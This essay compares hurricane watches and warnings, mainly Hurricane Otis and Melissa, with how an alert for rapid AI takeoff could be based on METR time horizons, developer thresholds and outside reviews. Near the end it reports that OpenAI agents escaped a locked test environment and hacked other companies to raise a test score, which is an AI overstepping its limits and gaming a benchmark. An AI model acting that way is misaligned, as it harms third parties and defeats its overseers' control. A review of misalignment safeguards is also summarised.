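A watch followed by a warning works only if the danger grows slowly enough for forecasters to see each step coming. In rapid intensification, a storm's maximum sustained winds rise by at least 35 mph in 24 hours, enough to turn a 50 mph tropical storm into an 85 mph hurricane. A hurricane warning should go out 36 hours before the dangerous winds, so if forecasters don't foresee the change, a town that has prepared for a tropical storm may get a hurricane warning with little or no watch before it. This happened on the Texas coast with Humberto in 2007.

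Acapulco, on Mexico's Pacific coast, received both a hurricane watch and a hurricane warning before Hurricane Otis struck in October 2023. But forecasters expected at most a Category 1 hurricane until the afternoon before Otis arrived, and it came ashore as a Category 5.

### Hurricane Otis, hour by hour

*Hurricane Otis* (Reinhart and Reinhart, 2024), the official account of the storm, estimates that tropical-storm-force winds reached the Acapulco area at about 1 a.m. on Wednesday, October 25. The table counts back from then and gives the winds and forecasts that the National Hurricane Center published at the time. All times are in Central Daylight Time. Mexico's government issued the alerts.

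| Advisory | Hours left | Winds (mph) | Highest winds forecast (mph) | Highest alert for Acapulco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday, 4 p.m. | 57 | 40 | 45 | None |
| Monday, 4 a.m. | 45 | 45 | 60 | Tropical storm watch |
| Monday, 10 a.m. | 39 | 45 | 65 | Tropical storm watch |
| Monday, 10 p.m. | 27 | 50 | 70 | Hurricane watch, since 4 p.m. |
| Tuesday, 10 a.m. | 15 | 70 | 90 | Hurricane warning, since 4 a.m. |
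| Tuesday, 4 p.m. | 9 | 125 | 140 | Hurricane warning |
| Tuesday, 7 p.m. | 6 | 145 | 160 | Hurricane warning |
| Tuesday, 10 p.m. | 3 | 160 | 160 | Hurricane warning |

On Sunday, Cangialosi and Bucci (2023) predicted in *Tropical Storm Otis Discussion Number 2* that Otis would stay at sea and weaken. They forecast that it would be about 250 miles away at the hour when its winds actually reached Acapulco. By early Monday, most models showed it moving toward the coast, and the National Hurricane Center forecast in *Tropical Storm Otis Discussion Number 4* (2023) that it would move inland in a few days, possibly much sooner.

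The models forecast different tracks partly because they forecast different storm structures. The National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Otis Discussion Number 5* (2023) explains that how deep and well organized Otis became would affect how fast it moved. A model that forecast too weak a storm could therefore also place it too far from land.

On Monday night, *Tropical Storm Otis Discussion Number 7* (Blake, 2023) noted a ring in satellite microwave data, a pattern that can accompany rapid intensification. None of the models showed Otis strengthening rapidly, apparently because of dry air and wind shear (winds that change with height and can pull a storm apart). Blake kept the forecast on the high side of the models, but it was still only 70 mph.

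Otis's winds then increased by about 104 mph in 21 hours. At that average rate, a storm with 60 mph winds would become a Category 3 hurricane, with winds of about 119 mph, in the 12 hours that normally separate a watch from a warning.

At 10 a.m. on Tuesday, the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Otis Discussion Number 9* (2023) put the winds at 70 mph and forecast a peak of 90 mph. Interpolating between the winds in the official report gives about 95 mph for that hour, so Otis was probably already stronger than its forecast peak.

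The only reconnaissance flight reached the storm that afternoon. At 2 p.m. the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Otis Tropical Cyclone Update* (2023) reported winds near 110 mph. The pressure at the storm's center fell by about 10 millibars in the 85 minutes between the crew's two measurements. At 4 p.m. the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Otis Discussion Number 10* (2023) forecast a Category 4 landfall, the first official forecast of a major hurricane. Blake raised the forecast to Category 5 at 7 p.m. in *Hurricane Otis Special Discussion Number 11* (2023), and by 10 p.m. was describing "a nightmare scenario" in *Hurricane Otis Discussion Number 12* (2023). Otis came ashore at 1:45 a.m. with winds of about 160 mph.

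### How much notice Acapulco had

The hurricane watch gave Acapulco 33 hours of notice and the hurricane warning gave 21, each 15 hours less than the American standard. The tropical storm watch and warning, which were for the weaker storm forecasters had expected, were only three hours short of the standard.

But those figures overstate how much notice people had of a catastrophe. Forecasters issue the same hurricane warning for 75 mph winds as for 160 mph winds, and the first forecast of a major hurricane came nine hours before the weather turned dangerous. Hillsborough County needs about 24 hours to evacuate, and a city the size of Acapulco could not have moved everyone at risk in nine hours, starting late on a Tuesday afternoon.

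There was little sign of the storm in the weather either. Otis was so small that tropical-storm-force winds began less than an hour before landfall, compared with 15 hours in the imaginary town. An Associated Press photograph published with *Hurricane Otis rapidly grows into Category 4 storm* (Rivera, 2023) shows tourists swimming in Acapulco on Tuesday.

Reinhart and Reinhart report that Otis killed at least 52 people, left 32 still missing, and caused $12 billion to $16 billion in damage. The National Hurricane Center's 48-hour forecasts of Otis's winds were wrong by an average of 59 mph, about four times the usual error in the eastern Pacific. Almost every model did worse than a simple baseline that uses only the storm's recent behavior and the behavior of past storms.

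Alerting extra coast on both sides of the expected path doesn't help when the forecast is wrong about the storm's strength. To guard against that error, forecasters can alert people to a stronger storm than the forecast shows. Mexico did this to a small extent when it kept Acapulco under a hurricane watch while the forecast was for 70 mph winds.

### Why forecasters did better with Melissa

Two years later, Hurricane Melissa also intensified rapidly before a Category 5 landfall, this time in Jamaica. Its winds rose by about 63 mph in 24 hours and 121 mph in 72. Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* reports that five days before landfall, when Melissa was a 45 mph tropical storm, the center predicted winds of about 145 mph over western Jamaica. Winds at landfall were about 185 mph, so the forecast was about 40 mph too low, a smaller error than the roughly 70 mph for Otis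 only 16 hours ahead.

Jamaica had nearly three days' notice that Hurricane Melissa would make landfall as a Category 5. The National Hurricane Center had never before forecast that a Category 1 storm would reach Category 5. Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin (2025) say in *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* that better regional hurricane models and sets of AI forecasts have made forecasters more confident about predicting large jumps in strength. But the models can't be the whole explanation, because the official forecasts of Melissa's intensity were more accurate than any model's up to four days ahead.

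Forecasters also had more measurements. The day before landfall, Air Force and NOAA aircraft were both dropping instruments into Melissa's eyewall, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 25* (2025).

Melissa also allowed more time, making landfall a week after it became a tropical storm, while Otis made landfall less than three days after it formed. Jamaica was already under a hurricane watch when the National Hurricane Center issued *Tropical Storm Melissa Advisory Number 12* (2025), more than four days before landfall. At that point Melissa had 45 mph winds and was barely moving. The watch came that early partly because of the storm's forecast strength and partly because it was slow and close to the island.

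Even with this notice, Melissa killed 45 people in Jamaica and did $8.8 billion in damage, about 41% of the country's annual output, according to The Watchers' *Post-season NHC report finds Melissa tied for strongest Atlantic hurricane* (2026). Three days' notice can let people evacuate, but it doesn't leave time to rebuild houses to withstand 185 mph winds.

In June 2025, Hurricane Erick struck southern Mexico as a Category 3, and forecasters underestimated how much it would strengthen before landfall, as they had with Otis. Erick is arguably more comparable to Otis than Melissa is, since it hit the same stretch of Pacific coast. Melissa is therefore not enough to conclude that forecasters can now predict another storm like Otis.

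### How good intensity forecasts are now

The table gives the average error, in mph, in the center's forecasts of maximum wind. The figures come from *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026).

| Hours ahead | Atlantic, 2020–2024 | Atlantic, 2025 | Eastern Pacific, 2020–2024 | Eastern Pacific, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 8 | 11 | 10 | 9 |
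| 48 | 12 | 16 | 15 | 12 |
| 72 | 13 | 18 | 18 | 12 |
| 120 | 16 | 23 | 21 | 16 |

The Atlantic errors look like a step backward, but the storms were harder to predict. To allow for that, the center compares its errors with those of the simple baseline. Skill is the percentage by which the official error is smaller:

Skill = 100 × (baseline error − official error) / baseline error

In 2025, the official 48-hour forecasts of Atlantic storm intensity had an average error of 15.8 mph, compared with 26.6 mph for the baseline. That gives a skill of 41%, up from 39% for 2020 to 2024. Skill at five days rose from 32% to 46%. By this measure, 2025 was one of the center's best years for intensity forecasts.

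Intensity errors have fallen only modestly in two decades, while track errors one to three days ahead have fallen by about 75%. Average errors also obscure the cases that matter most for alerts, when storms intensify rapidly. Atlantic storms did so 23 times in 2025, and these episodes accounted for about a tenth of all forecasts.

From 2023 to 2025, the official forecasts predicted a larger share of the episodes of rapid strengthening than any model available in real time. They also had a better threat score, which counts misses and false alarms equally. But beating the models is a low standard when they miss most of the strengthening in a storm like Otis, and the official forecasts for the eastern Pacific still tended to predict too little strengthening.

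Wind speed forecasts made 48 hours ahead are typically off by 12 to 16 mph, which is a problem for an alert system built around a 74 mph threshold. If forecasters expect a storm to arrive with 65 mph winds, an underestimate of ordinary size would mean it arrives as a hurricane.

### What AI models add

Google DeepMind's model also predicts intensity well, though its lead is smaller than it is for storm tracks. On the same set of Atlantic forecasts in 2025, its average error at 48 hours was 14 mph, compared with 15 mph for the official forecast. The main American global model was off by 23 mph, and the European one by 28 mph, slightly worse than the baseline. In the past, forecasters had mostly needed specialized hurricane models for useful intensity guidance, but in 2025 they also got it from a global model.

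In the eastern Pacific the official forecasts were better, by about 1 mph at 48 hours and 3 mph at 72. When Cangialosi and colleagues looked only at Atlantic storms that intensified rapidly in 2025, the DeepMind model did about as well as one of the conventional hurricane models and worse than the official forecasts. AI models have few past storms like Otis to learn from, so low average errors don't guarantee that they would predict the next one.

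### Alerting for a reasonable worst case

One remedy is to base an alert on the strongest storm that is reasonably likely, instead of the most likely one. On Monday night, for example, when forecasters expected 70 mph from Otis, they could have used the wind speed with a 10% chance of being exceeded, as on the experimental maps shown to Floridians.

The average 48-hour error in the eastern Pacific was then about 15 mph. If errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation was about 19 mph, and the storm had a 10% chance of exceeding about 94 mph, which is 1.28 standard deviations above the forecast. That would justify a hurricane watch, which Acapulco already had. But 94 mph is still only Category 1 strength, more than 60 mph weaker than the storm that arrived.

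So a worst case calculated from ordinary forecast errors would not have been enough. Forecasters would have had to add what they knew about this storm, such as the ring in microwave images and the very warm water in the storm's path, and tell officials that a major hurricane was unlikely but possible.

Preparing for a stronger storm leads to more false alarms at the level where they are most expensive, because more people have to move. On the Tampa Bay evacuation route described earlier, going up one evacuation level added 6.5 hours. Some storms, such as Jerry in 2025, also fail to strengthen as predicted. If the extra preparation costs a tenth of the loss it prevents, it is worthwhile only when the chance of the stronger storm is above 10%. Rapid intensification is about that common among Atlantic forecasts in a busy year, so preparing for it every time would roughly break even at best.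 To do better, forecasters need some sign that a particular storm is riskier than average.

### Skipping the watch

Forecasters can also issue a warning without issuing a watch first. American rules call for a watch first only "whenever possible", and insisting on one when a storm is changing quickly would use up hours that people need.

In the earlier evacuation example, skipping the preparatory stage wastes a little on average if there is time to wait for the next forecast, but saves much more if that forecast will come too late to act on.

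If Mexico had issued a hurricane warning instead of a watch on Monday afternoon, Acapulco would have had 33 hours under a warning rather than 21. But given typical forecast errors, that night's forecast of 70 mph implied only about a 40% chance that Otis would be a hurricane at landfall, and American hurricane warnings have proved correct 73% of the time. A warning says that hurricane conditions are "expected", and regularly issuing one at 40% would make that word mean much less. Acapulco would also still have been preparing for a much weaker hurricane than the one that hit.

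### Measuring the storm more often

When the aircraft reached Otis, satellite estimates of its winds ranged from about 70 to 105 mph. The official report puts the winds at 115 mph. The standard satellite method limits how quickly its estimates can rise, which keeps them steady for most storms but made them lag behind Otis.

A flight on Tuesday morning might have exposed the error several hours sooner. A flight on Monday would have found a weak storm, although data from the flight could have improved the models. Reinhart and Reinhart also describe an experimental satellite analysis that estimated peak winds of 130 to 152 mph for 11 a.m. on Tuesday, three hours before the first report from the aircraft. That estimate was probably too high, but it would have been a better guide than 70 mph if it had been available to forecasters at the time and they had trusted it.

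More flights would require more aircraft and crews, and many would go to storms that never threaten anyone. Aircraft are scarce enough that in September 2025 a NOAA jet flew around two Atlantic systems, Humberto and Imelda, on the same missions. Cangialosi and colleagues think extra observations are why forecasts are more accurate while American watches and warnings are in effect. But for intensity, they found this improvement only in forecasts three to five days ahead. In the last two days, more measurements may mainly help forecasters see sooner that the forecast has failed.

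### Preparations that need little notice

The remaining option is to use protective measures that can be completed within nine hours. Many of the deaths from Otis appear to have happened in or near Acapulco Bay, where hundreds of small boats sank or disappeared. Getting people off boats takes far less time than evacuating a city, and officials could reasonably order it under a watch, or even for a strong tropical storm.

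For people on land, the quickest protection is a strong building nearby. Cities have to choose these buildings in advance, because a tall concrete building is not necessarily safe. In Acapulco, Otis damaged about 80% of the hotels and blew out the windows of many high-rises. Refuges need protected windows or interior rooms and must be above the storm surge.

A city pays for shutters, refuges and stronger roofs years before it knows whether it will need them, and people in a refuge are still in the storm's path. But a city that can shelter people within a few hours can wait for a much better forecast, and it loses less when the forecast is as wrong as it was for Otis.

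## What an AI takeoff alert could be based on today

On November 10, 2026, the AI developer Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market debut that it had met a threshold in its own safety policy. The threshold concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Zinner reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that the company based its decision on how fast its research is moving and on the models it expects to build, rather than on the abilities of its current models. This is probably the closest thing yet to an official takeoff alert, and like a hurricane warning, it is based on a forecast.

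An AI takeoff alert would warn of a sharp speed-up in AI progress. It would be for everyone who has to be ready, such as security teams at AI companies, regulators, and operators of software that a much stronger model could break into. It could be based on tests of AI models and records of how AI companies do their research. Unlike hurricane forecasters, who agree on what counts as a hurricane and own their instruments, people watching for an AI takeoff have no agreed definition of one, and many of the best tests and records belong to the companies producing the speed-up.

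### Definitions that observation could settle

Anthropic's threshold is a doubled pace. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, reports forecasts for a larger speedup. The median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute, which counts both computing power and better methods, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, who have outstanding forecasting records, gave it 8%. A hypothetical panel of experts would settle the question by judging the relative economic value of different models.

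Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) distinguishes this from an intelligence explosion, in which progress would keep accelerating after AI took over the research, even if computing power stayed fixed.

METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR (2026) also thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest model, could fully automate AI research. The table applies these findings to each definition.

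| Definition of takeoff | Evidence in fall 2026 | Is an alert due? |
|---|---|---|
| Progress doubles in pace | Best estimate is about 2 at one company | Yes, and it may be late |
| Progress triples in pace | At the top of the plausible range | Possibly |
| AI does all the research | Unlikely with the newest Claude model | Depends on how soon it is expected |
| Progress keeps accelerating after that | Nobody can observe this yet | Only a forecast could justify one |

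A doubled pace doesn't show whether an explosion will follow. Davidson breaks the feedback loop into three steps: better models do more research work, more work adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Suppose each improvement leads to another one r times as large. If r is 0.7 and the first improvement is 1, the improvements eventually total 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3. If r is 1.2, every improvement is larger than the last. The two cases could look much alike early on.

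Davidson thinks the recent evidence points only moderately toward an intelligence explosion. The pace of progress roughly doubled without a matching acceleration in computing power, which counts against the strictest versions of the theory that computing power limits progress. Computing power could still become the bottleneck later, when research needs more and larger experiments.

Even "twice as fast" depends on the scale used to measure capability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no equivalent of degrees Celsius, where one more degree always means the same amount of extra heat. Suppose the length of task a model can handle rises from 4 hours to 8 in four months, then from 8 to 16 in the next four. The pace is steady if measured in doublings, but it has doubled if measured in hours. An alert triggered by a doubling of the pace in hours would go off every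 four months during regular exponential growth, so its definition has to specify the scale as well as the threshold.

### Time horizons

The best-known public indicator is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that an AI model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it works:

1. Skilled people, mostly professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, attempt a set of tasks, and METR records how long their successful attempts take.
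2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time.

A simple version of that curve is p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k), where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the time horizon (the task length at which p is 50%) and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 27 hours and k is 1, the agent succeeds at least 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about 7 hours, so people who need reliable work can only give it tasks much shorter than its time horizon.

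A 27-hour horizon doesn't mean the model can work alone for 27 hours, or do everything a person can do in that time. METR's tasks are self-contained, and computers can score them. The people METR timed were new to the material, so they took longer than someone who already knew the project would have. AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge their work as a whole.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and have reached up to 27 hours for public models. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, so by November 2027 models would handle tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks.

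It is less clear that the growth itself is speeding up. Anthropic says the doubling time has fallen from seven months to about four, but its own examples rise from about four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later and 12 hours a year after that. The first increase is more than twentyfold and the second is eightfold. Those are three models from one company, so they can't establish a slowdown, but these figures alone don't show a takeoff either.

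The tests' tasks are also becoming too short to measure the most capable models. METR (2026) noted in a February progress report that the tasks behind the original chart mostly took people eight hours or less. METR's next set was unreliable above 16 hours, so METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours. The November figures come from a set with longer tasks, but these are expensive because having two people attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work. Each evaluation of a model then takes at least a week or two, and METR doesn't have the staff to test every release.

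Tasks that call for judgment are even harder to score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction is more like these tasks than like fixing a program, so performance on them may better indicate how far AI is from doing all the research.

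### Measuring the research itself

Another approach is to measure how much of the research AI does. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Research speeds up by less than this share might suggest, because writing code is only part of the work. If writing code takes half of a team's time and AI does 80% of it instantly, the team still has 60% of its old work left. It then moves about 1.7 times as fast, compared with five times if AI did 80% of all the work. The share of code is also near its maximum, so it can't rise much further even if AI takes over more of the research.

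The share of decisions that AI could make would be more informative. Anthropic took 129 moments at which one of its researchers had gone down a wrong path and asked Claude models what they would have done next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged that the best model's suggestion beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong, these percentages are weak evidence of whether Claude has better judgment than researchers in general, but the increase is more meaningful.

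Staff can also estimate their own speed-up. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks this estimate is somewhat too high.

A randomized experiment doesn't rely on such impressions. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly gave them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both Anthropic models. With Fable 5, people needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared two models, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with no AI. Speeding up a program is also an unusually easy kind of research to score.

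The most direct measurement is how fast a company's models are improving, including unreleased ones. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data and staff interviews. As Bot Mutiny reports, METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks and found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses give results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

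METR guesses that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone raised it to 1.8 times the earlier pace, just short of doubling. Whether AI-driven progress has crossed a threshold can therefore depend on a guess about causes, which outsiders can rarely check. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* recounts that when Mythos Preview turned out far more capable than earlier models, Anthropic credited human research, but said this was also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly".

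The table shows who can see each indicator.

| Indicator | Recent reading | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizons of public models | Up to 27 hours | Everyone |
| Speed-up in METR's experiment | 1.8 times, compared with an older model | Everyone |
| Share of code written by AI | More than 80% at Anthropic | Developers, who choose what to publish |
| Staff estimates of their own speed-up | 4 times at Anthropic | Developers, who choose what to publish |
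| Pace of improvement, including unreleased models | 1.9 times at Anthropic | Developers and the reviewers they admit |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace hasn't changed, apart from one jump at Mythos. That argument is hard to defend once unreleased internal models are counted. A public monitor that relies on released models can therefore miss evidence of acceleration, a little like a forecaster who has satellite pictures but no aircraft.

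### Developers' thresholds

Large AI developers have written safety frameworks that commit them to act when their models reach certain levels of ability. The current version of Anthropic's voluntary framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on July 8. An earlier version set the threshold for AI research at compressing two years of 2018 to 2024 AI progress into one year. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the pace of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity, and Anthropic then clarified the definition. The two differ because researchers who work twice as fast still have to wait for their experiments to run.

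The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also has two, one for accelerating AI research and one for automating it.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress | High: AI helps each researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would. Critical: a superhuman AI research scientist, or a new model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time, sustained for months | Acceleration: AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past. Automation: AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |
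| Safety margin | The company can count models it expects to have | High comes well before Critical | Tests have a lower "alert threshold" |
| Response | Public risk reports, with outside review | High: stronger security. Critical: stop development until safeguards are ready | Stronger security, and a safety case before large-scale internal use |
| Who decides | The company | Its leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group | Internal councils |
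| Crossed? | Yes, by its own decision in November 2026 | Neither, as of GPT-5 in August 2025 | Neither, as of Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 |
| Closer to | "Expected" | High: "possible". Critical: "expected" or later | Alert threshold: "possible". Main thresholds: "expected" or later |

In an earlier version of its stock market filing, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, which is close to the wording of a watch. In the November 10 version, it said that it had met the threshold because of what it expects, which is closer to a warning. The day before, it had published its assessment that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. As Zinner says, both can be true, since the assessment is about a single model and the filing is about where the research is heading. Similarly, forecasters can issue a hurricane warning for a storm that is not yet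 a hurricane.

One of the triggers for OpenAI's Critical threshold would come later than any hurricane alert. If progress has to run at five times its 2024 speed for several months before the threshold is crossed, the company will be confirming a takeoff that has already happened. The other trigger, a superhuman research agent, could come earlier. Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold can also be crossed only after AI has sped up progress. Google DeepMind's lower alert threshold is the best-designed margin of the three, because it is meant to go off before a model reaches the dangerous level, in time for the next round of tests.

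None of these thresholds comes with instructions for anyone outside the company. People under a hurricane warning know to finish their preparations and to leave if officials tell them to. A regulator or a hospital that read Anthropic's filing would have learned that something had happened but not how to respond.

### Checking the issuer's readings

A company that issues alerts about its own research has reasons to interpret its measurements in its own favor, so it matters whether outsiders can check them. METR has tried to do this several times. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other problems, the report relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions.

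Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, was a harder test. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". The private version, which METR also read, was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that its central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

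The uncertainty METR later found was too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the measurements could not support the gap below the threshold that "not yet" implied. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered another part of the same report, on the danger that models might act against their developers' intentions. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because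 its models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They were much less confident in the safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The reviewers also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This is the review's most serious finding for an alert system, because a low reading is not reassuring if the methods would produce one even when the danger was high. The main reason for calling the risk low will also disappear as models become more capable.

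METR had far better access for its November assessment. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about 15 interviews. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. As a result, outsiders can't check how METR reached its published conclusions.

Cotra (2026) had argued in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Rival companies could then learn from it, independent scientists could form their own views, and everyone could tell good evaluators from those that are just friendly to the companies. Cotra works at METR, so this is partly a standard for her own organization, and the November report could not fully meet it.

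Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, goes further and argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR discloses the ties itself. According to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it free use of their models. In METR's favor, it publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold just before the company's stock market debut, and five days later Anthropic declared that the threshold had been met. The timing doesn't prove that METR caused the change, but the public disagreement shows that METR does more than repeat the company's claims.

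The check was also slow. METR's verdict on the July 15 models came out on November 5, just over 16 weeks later, which is about as long as time horizons now take to double.

### Those who expect no takeoff

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes between improving AI methods, building useful products, and adopting those products. Companies and governments adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and many skills can be learned only through expensive trials in the real world. A model can therefore improve very quickly on benchmarks without a similar jump in its effects.

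Much of the recent evidence fits their argument about benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and developers can train models by trial and error. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six leading models on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people share METR's chart as a sign that AI will soon replace many knowledge workers, although the chart measures software tasks.

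Anthropic's evidence from inside its own company counts against the view that adoption must be slow. An AI company can adopt its own models as soon as they work, so AI research may be the field where slow adoption matters least. Some effects also don't need wide adoption. In its first weeks with a limited group of users, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software.

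Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Clear results to the contrary would be evidence that they had underestimated AI. Results on open-ended tasks would probably also convince them more than longer time horizons would. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed METR's move toward such tasks, and he was not surprised that models did badly on them.

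In a joint article with *AI 2027* authors, whose scenario has AI taking over AI research within a few years, they also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should look out for one. Both sides therefore support monitoring. They disagree mainly about how likely a takeoff is, which should affect how much to spend on preparing for it.

### The evidence dilemma

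The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written for governments by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared and make some measures impossible. Hurricane forecasters face the same choice when they decide whether to issue a watch.

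Any measurement of pace trades lead time against certainty. Suppose the pace of AI progress suddenly triples, and a monitor reports the average pace over the past 12 months. That average would take six months to reach double the old pace and a year to reach triple. A three-month average would reach double in six weeks, but it would rest on only a few new models, so one unusually good or bad release could cause a false alarm or hide a real change.

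METR's figure for Anthropic covers about a year of faster progress and still ranges from 1.5 to 2.8. Nobody issued an alert when that year began, and forecasts at the time gave little reason to. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Underestimating a rare event once does not necessarily make someone a bad forecaster. A hurricane center can test its probabilities against hundreds of storms, but nobody has a record of past takeoffs to test a 20% or an 8% chance against.

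## Timing a takeoff watch and a takeoff warning

Hurricane forecasters time an alert by estimating when the danger will arrive and subtracting the hours people need to respond. An alerting body could do the same for an AI takeoff. If the time horizons of public AI models keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow from 27 hours to a month of skilled work by about September 2027. If a one-month time horizon is the danger level, a response that takes three months can start as late as June 2027, but one that takes a year should have begun in September 2026.

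Nobody appears to have published a plan for takeoff watches and warnings, so applying the hurricane procedure to AI relies on analogy. The arithmetic applies well to AI, but the analogy is harder to apply to people's reactions, because people cause a takeoff and may speed up or slow down when they hear an alert.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause training its models, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

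A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The next day, Nolan (2026) reported more than 1,200 signers in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Willison (2026) later put the number at 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that the signers wanted the means to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Forecasters issue a hurricane watch for a similar reason, so that people can prepare to act later.

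Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September, arguing that companies must slow the growth of their models' capabilities now so that work on preventing harm can keep up. That is closer to what people do under a warning. At the end of the month, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

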